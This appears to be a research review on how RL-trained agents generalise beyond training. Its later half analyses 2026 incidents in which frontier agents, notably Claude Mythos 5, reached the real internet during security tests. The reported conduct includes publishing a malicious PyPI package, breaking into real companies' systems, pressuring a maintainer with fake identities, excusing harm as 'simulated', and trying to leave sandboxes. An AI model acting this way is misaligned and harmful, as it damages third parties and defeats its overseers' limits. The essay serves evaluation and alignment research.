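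Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone and tested them on other subjects. One copy learned by RL, and two others imitated a larger model's solutions, one with long reasoning and one without. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, the base model averaged 45.7, the RL copy 53.2, and the imitating copies 21.1 and 29.0.

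Some of the low scores are too low to be explained by forgetting. One test asks for a yes-or-no judgement on whether an answer contains invented information, and the imitating copies scored 2.3% and 3.3%. A model that knew nothing could get about half right by guessing, so most of the failures probably came from answers in a form that the test did not accept.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to larger shifts in the imitating models' internal representations. Their measurements on these tests fit that explanation poorly. The imitating copy with the worst scores shifted by 38.2, only slightly more than the RL copy's 36.9. The other imitating copy shifted by 113.7 but scored somewhat better than the first.

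In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a setting closer to the coding agent's. Their method, LLM-in-Sandbox, gives a model a container with a terminal and a file editor. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by RL, then tested them without the container, as ordinary text models. The general tasks in the table were questions about documents stored as files in the sandbox.

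| Tested without a sandbox | Before training | RL on general tasks, text only | RL on general tasks, in the sandbox | RL on software tasks, in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46.0 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 47.5 |
| Physics | 22.9 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 21.3 |
| Chemistry | 56.4 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Biomedicine | 10.2 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Long documents | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Following instructions | 33.7 | 35.3 | 33.7 | 33.0 |

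Training on software tasks in the sandbox changed the other scores by between −1.6 and +3.0 points, so there is little sign that the model got worse at subjects it never practised. Training on general tasks in the sandbox gave slightly better results. Cheng and colleagues think that habits from the sandbox carried over into plain text, and self-checking phrases did rise from 20 to 37 per answer. A larger coding model also improved on most subjects after training on the general tasks, but its score for following instructions fell from 34.7 to 31.7.

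This sandbox had internet access, which makes the study less useful for the present question. During the general training, the share of turns in which the small model fetched something from outside or installed a package rose from 0.8% to 4.1%. Repeating the software training with the network blocked and adding test questions about networks would come very close to the missing experiment.

Skills also carry over between harnesses, the programs that supply an agent's tools and manage its turns. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a model in one harness and found gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points in two others. Training in all three raised those gains to 9.5 and 20.3 points, so training in one harness missed much of the possible improvement.

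### Tools that were missing from training

A more direct test gives a trained agent new actions. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model by RL to use the tools of some simulated applications, and withheld the tools of others. At test time the prompt described all the tools. The trained model completed 70.8% of tasks that needed only familiar tools and 61.2% of those that needed a new one. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on this split, scored 70.8% and 58.5%, so the second group of tasks is probably just harder.

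The agent did have trouble recognising what the new tools had in common with the old ones. Its activations grouped tool calls by application, so the activations for searching a shop were far from those for searching a music service. When Fang and colleagues added a training term that brought together the activations for calls with the same function, success with new tools rose to 70.0%. Success with familiar tools rose almost as much, to 78.2%.

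Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, changed the tools in more ways. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model by RL and another by imitation, in a sandbox with simple map and calculation tools. When a new tool could replace several steps of a familiar routine, the RL agent used it. The RL agent also followed instructions in error messages to switch tools, whereas the agent trained by imitation tended to continue as if the first call had worked. These results are an encouraging sign that an agent trained offline could use a network connection after learning that it has one.

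Both agents failed when the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to be used, even though the documentation stated the new order. As training went on, both also became worse at looking for alternatives after an empty result. A notice that the network is open may therefore be enough for a single download, but less reliable if the whole routine has to change.

The agents' reactions to a fatal error show how much an agent's actions can differ from what it knows. When a necessary tool failed and no substitute existed, the imitating agent ignored the error. The RL agent often wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this behaviour to rewards designed as if every task had a solution. OpenAI addressed the same problem by rewarding codex-1 for admitting when resources were missing.

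### Performance that returns after a little retraining

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what it had learned. They trained it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

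Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%. The same procedure brought accuracy back to 96% even at the end of the training on new people, tens of thousands of steps later. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts throughout. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, and argue that the early steps of training on new people had disrupted how the model applied its knowledge to the task.

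Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how this can happen. Facts about different people share much of their structure, so when the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, training also shifts the representations of old facts in a common direction. Suppose the right answer to an old question has a score of 5, the next-highest answer from the same group has 3, and an answer typical of the new data has 2. A shift that adds 4 to the new answers makes the model answer wrongly, because the new answer now has 6. The right answer still scores higher than the other answer from its group, and removing the shift makes it the model's top answer again.

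In experiments by Palit and colleagues, recall of the old facts sometimes collapsed and then partly returned while the model was still training only on new ones. Recall then declined slowly because of changes specific to each fact, and they regard this decline as the real forgetting. A container in which every download fails with the same error resembles the case with concentrated answers, so an early loss of the behaviour could well be reversible, though long training runs leave more time for the slow decline.

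Retraining tests need a control, because a capable model learns most things quickly. If an agent relearns how to download files after 100 examples, researchers should check how many it needs to learn a comparable skill it never had. Retraining can also fail to restore performance, as with the chat models in *Predicting vs. Acting* that still performed worse than their base models after both had the same further training on text.

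*Deep Ignorance* (2025) restricts training data instead of actions. It filters text on dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data, with the aim of making open-weight models resist later tampering. A new prompt or a few examples can't bring back knowledge that a model never learned, though the model may still infer some of it from related material. The coding agent, however, read about the internet before it entered the container. Reconnecting the machine and showing the agent a few successful downloads may be enough to make it download files again, whereas the filtered model would need the missing text.

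## Frontier agents that met the real internet during tests

In 2026, several frontier agents reached the real internet during tests that should have kept them away from it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) compares what those models could recognise, what they wrote and what they did, which makes it a useful case study of the difference between having knowledge and using it.

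### Seven runs with an open connection

Anthropic found four incidents, involving seven runs that each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts said the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

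Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, because it expected a computer in the exercise to install it. Fifteen real machines installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later, and the model then got into a security company's database. After the test shut down its target machine, an internal research model of similar ability searched elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional company in its exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible, tried to quit, and entered a third party's system after the quit command failed.

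These agents could all still use the internet. For example, Mythos 5 looked for email providers, phone numbers and ways to pay for them so that it could register with PyPI. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations or don't let the model act on the real world, so the incidents fit the other evidence that such training preserves factual knowledge. They are not a clean test, because Anthropic does not say how much of the training took place without a network.

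### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't reliably act as its developers intend. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. Designers of security exercises include realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real.

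According to the July account, Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if this were the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the authorities behind the websites' security certificates, and partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The authorities and the date were both genuine. If most of the model's training text came from before 2026, the correct date could have looked staged. Out-of-date knowledge may therefore have contributed to the false belief, whatever the effect of training in sandboxes.

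At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models, recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task and motivated reasoning. The models may have interpreted new evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. Anthropic still thought the test had contributed to the problem. It now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as an order not to use the internet, instead of as claims about the environment.

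The September assessment withdrew the July explanation. Anthropic had inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote, and it later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. For the new assessment, its researchers also inserted questions into the transcripts, replayed parts of them with edited evidence, and used tools that interpret a model's activations.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR's separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on an August risk report, so it does not check the incident analysis.

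### Recognising real systems one output at a time

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a separate instance of the model, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs were likely to have come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real for only about 1% of actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address the question for 27%.

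The two percentages measure different things, because the separate instances had to answer a direct question, whereas the figure for the run counts only what the model happened to write. The actions where the model took no position explain little of the gap, however, because it treated the evidence as real in less than 2% of the actions where it did take one. A more serious problem is that Anthropic does not give a matching figure for outputs from a simulated network. If the separate instances would have called most of those real too, the 79% would be weak evidence that they could tell the difference.

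The original instance also had a reason to doubt that the internet was real, because its prompt had said it was in a simulation. Suppose the prompt justified only a 1% chance that the internet was real, and each output was four times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. One output would raise the chance to about 4%, so assuming a simulation would still be reasonable. Ten independent outputs would raise it above 99.9%. Actual outputs are not independent, because one very elaborate simulation could produce all of them, but a careful agent would at least have tested that possibility, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically.

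The internal research model did run such tests, and wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real. In its reasoning, it classed 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. Separate instances classed 66% of the same evidence as real. This comparison is fairer because the model was addressing the same question as the separate instances. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model wrongly concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. When asked about this afterwards, it always admitted at least some bias.

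The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had the relevant knowledge is that its answers changed within a single run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. The share then rose to about 40% after a compaction, in which a shorter summary replaces an overlong transcript.

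The model's weights were the same throughout, so these swings must come from the text in its context rather than from a gap in what it learned in training. This fits Li and colleagues' suspicion that general-purpose models have "local" world models, since the model could identify a real system when asked about a single output but seldom did so in the middle of a task.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described its answer as private (27%) than in ordinary answers (13%). Some of the changes may therefore be in what the model reported rather than in what it represented.

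### Changing the evidence

Anthropic next replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered outputs. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%, and adding signs of a simulation made no clear difference to its actions. At an earlier point, when the model was only exploring, it acted outside its sandbox in 74% to 89% of replays, whatever evidence it saw.

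Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. It is less clear how much the model's belief had changed, since it could write that a target might be real while still considering that very unlikely. When researchers asked directly about real-world effects at the end of the replays, the model acknowledged them in 10% of answers with the original evidence and 17% with the added signs of a real system, and the error bars overlapped. The added evidence may have prompted the model to comment without persuading it that the system was real.

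The effect was much larger when the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, not an emulation. The model then never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Mythos 5 was therefore not wholly indifferent to whether its target was real. It may have needed near certainty before it would stop, or it may have taken the statement as a warning from the people running the exercise, because ordinary websites don't include such statements.

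Reminders about the limits of the task worked only briefly. When the model had just read a message restricting it to the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The result also matters for testing agents trained in a container. If researchers tell such an agent that the network is now open, and it ignores the message some turns later, it may still know that the network is open and be able to act on that knowledge, so they should put the message immediately before the decision.

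Mythos 5 also contradicted itself when the researchers asked why it was proceeding after it had conceded some chance of real harm. In 56% of cases it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7% of cases.

Anthropic also examined the model's activations with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 actions, and 44 of these had a description indicating that something was real. In one case, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the description referred to a real one. Using a second tool, Anthropic found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of token positions where the model called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a matched comparison. These results hint that the activations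 represented doubts missing from the model's written reasoning. But the descriptions can include invented details, and Anthropic considers the evidence inconclusive.

### Agents that knew the target was real

A model could attack a real company without believing it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, and carried on. When asked at different points, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. It thought the organisers had most likely arranged for a real company to take part.

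Replays confirmed that the second belief mattered more. With the transcript unaltered, Opus 4.7 took some action against the company in 69% of replays. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years hardly changed this (67%), as expected if the model already thought the company was real. A notice on the company's system denying permission reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those actions were read-only. An explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero. The model raised ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays, although when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

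The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. This reasoning differs from the motive Anthropic suspects in Mythos 5, and it shows that a model can wrongly include real systems in its task without concluding that they are fake. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit eight times.

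For the internal research model, by contrast, the belief that a company was real affected what it did. Anthropic replayed ten turns from the point where the model had recognised a real company. The model stopped in only 5.5% of these replays, so its decision to stop in the original run was probably lucky. (If each stretch of ten turns carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance within 100 turns would be 43%, but Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent.) When Anthropic changed the company's details to make it look fictional, the rate fell to zero. When it began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, the model stopped every time.

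To understand these cases, we need to separate an agent's belief about whether a system is real from its belief about whether that system is part of the task. An agent can be wrong about both and still have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

### Whether sandbox training caused the belief

Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated. This is plausible, since an agent that has encountered thousands of imitation shops and websites, and has never done harm by misusing one, has good reason to expect the next one to be an imitation too.

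Anthropic found such reasoning in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's RL episodes. In these, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it by reasoning that the website or application was not real. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. The behaviour was concentrated in computer-use tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. The table shows how often it occurred in some interactive tasks of this kind.

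| Model and stage of RL | Harmful acts excused as simulated |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, late | 0.022% |
| Opus 4.8, late | 0.074% |
| Mythos Preview, late | 0.081% |
| Opus 4.6, late | 0.089% |
| Mythos 5, late | 0.14% |
| Opus 5, late | 0.21% |
| Mythos 5, early | 0.65% |

The rate at which Mythos 5 made this excuse fell by almost four fifths over RL, which suggests that RL in simulations did not steadily teach the model to make it. Other forms of biased reasoning, such as deciding that a test would not detect a broken rule, also fell, from 3.4% to 2.0% of Mythos 5's episodes, and stayed nearly flat in three of the other four models examined. Anthropic found no single root cause.

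These figures are better evidence about excuses than about beliefs. An episode counted only if it contained both a harmful act and a statement that the surroundings were simulated. Suppose that early in training a model behaves badly in 1% of episodes and gives this excuse in 65% of those, so the rate is 0.65%. Later it behaves badly in 0.16% of episodes and gives the excuse in 90% of those, so the rate is about 0.14%. The rate has fallen, as it did for Mythos 5, even though the model has become more likely to give the excuse when it behaves badly. The rates also predict behaviour poorly across models, since Opus 5 has a higher rate late in training than Mythos 5 but did better in most of Anthropic's tests.

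The 79% result is evidence against sandbox training having given Mythos 5 a general tendency to take things for simulations. Such a tendency should have affected the separate instances too, since they had the same training, yet they usually judged the outputs to be real. The training may still have created a narrower tendency that appears only when the model is working through a task with tools, because that is when it encountered simulations in training. Testing for this would require giving the same long transcript to checkpoints from before and after RL.

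There is better evidence that the rewards inside the sandbox matter. Anthropic makes some training tasks impossible on purpose and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few such tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable. It now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a copy from a checkpoint midway through RL with a wider set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the average was 5.2 for the checkpoint, 2.8 for that copy and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

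Some of these tasks are altered versions of ordinary training environments, so the better-behaved copy did not need to leave the sandbox to improve. The opposite change made behaviour worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, and it attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. Such behaviour therefore seems to depend more on what an agent is rewarded for when it cannot do its task properly than on training in simulations itself.

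Training in closed environments does not reliably stop agents from trying to get out of them. In simulated coding and data tasks that an agent could not finish inside its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 70%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### People as well as websites

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had its own incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of security exercises with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

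AISI knew the internet connection was open in this incident, because it had allowed access so that agents could download tools. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the agent think that no permitted solution existed, but it sometimes behaved the same way without that error. In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

AISI and Anthropic published follow-up investigations on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that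 an attack would harm real people. Again, the model did not act on what it could recognise. The investigation found similar results in models from other companies, so the cause is probably not specific to Anthropic's training.

The people in a recreation are in fact simulated, but a model can reach that correct conclusion through bad reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in simulations as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

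### Better conduct or better detection of tests

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. AISI uses the term "evaluation awareness" when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

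A model that recognises a test may become more reckless because it thinks nobody real can be hurt, or more careful because it thinks someone is assessing its conduct. In Anthropic's simulated exercises from September, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and acted on it less often when they did. This suggests that improved training reduced the harmful behaviour, unless the newer models recognised tests of their conduct without writing it down.

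Replays of the real incidents contain genuine outputs from the internet, so the models are less likely to have recognized them as tests. At the main decision points in three transcripts, Mythos 5.1 declined to continue in about 75% to 85% of replays. Opus 5 was less consistent, always declining in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never in the internal research model's transcript. The replays covered only one turn and began with another model's actions, so they may not predict what either model would do in a run of its own.

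These results again show that a model's stated beliefs are only loosely connected to its actions. Opus 4.8, like Mythos 5, seldom acknowledged that the systems in the Mythos 5 transcript were real, but it declined to continue in about 80% of replays, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5.

Sandbox training could also make a model better at telling tests from reality. Sandboxes may share recognisable features, such as repeated file layouts or users who write like language models, and long RL gives a model many chances to learn them. Showing this would require comparing how often the model says "this is a test" in simulated and real environments, because an overall increase could just reflect a bias towards that answer. A model that says so in 95% of simulated environments and 90% of real ones mostly has that bias, while one that says so in 95% of simulated environments and 5% of real ones can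 tell them apart.

Anthropic's measurements during RL cannot distinguish these cases, because the relevant tasks used only simulated websites and applications, so the model was right whenever it called them simulated. To distinguish them, researchers would need to give checkpoints from throughout RL a mix of real and simulated transcripts, matched for content and length, and record how often each checkpoint calls the transcripts simulated and what it does next.
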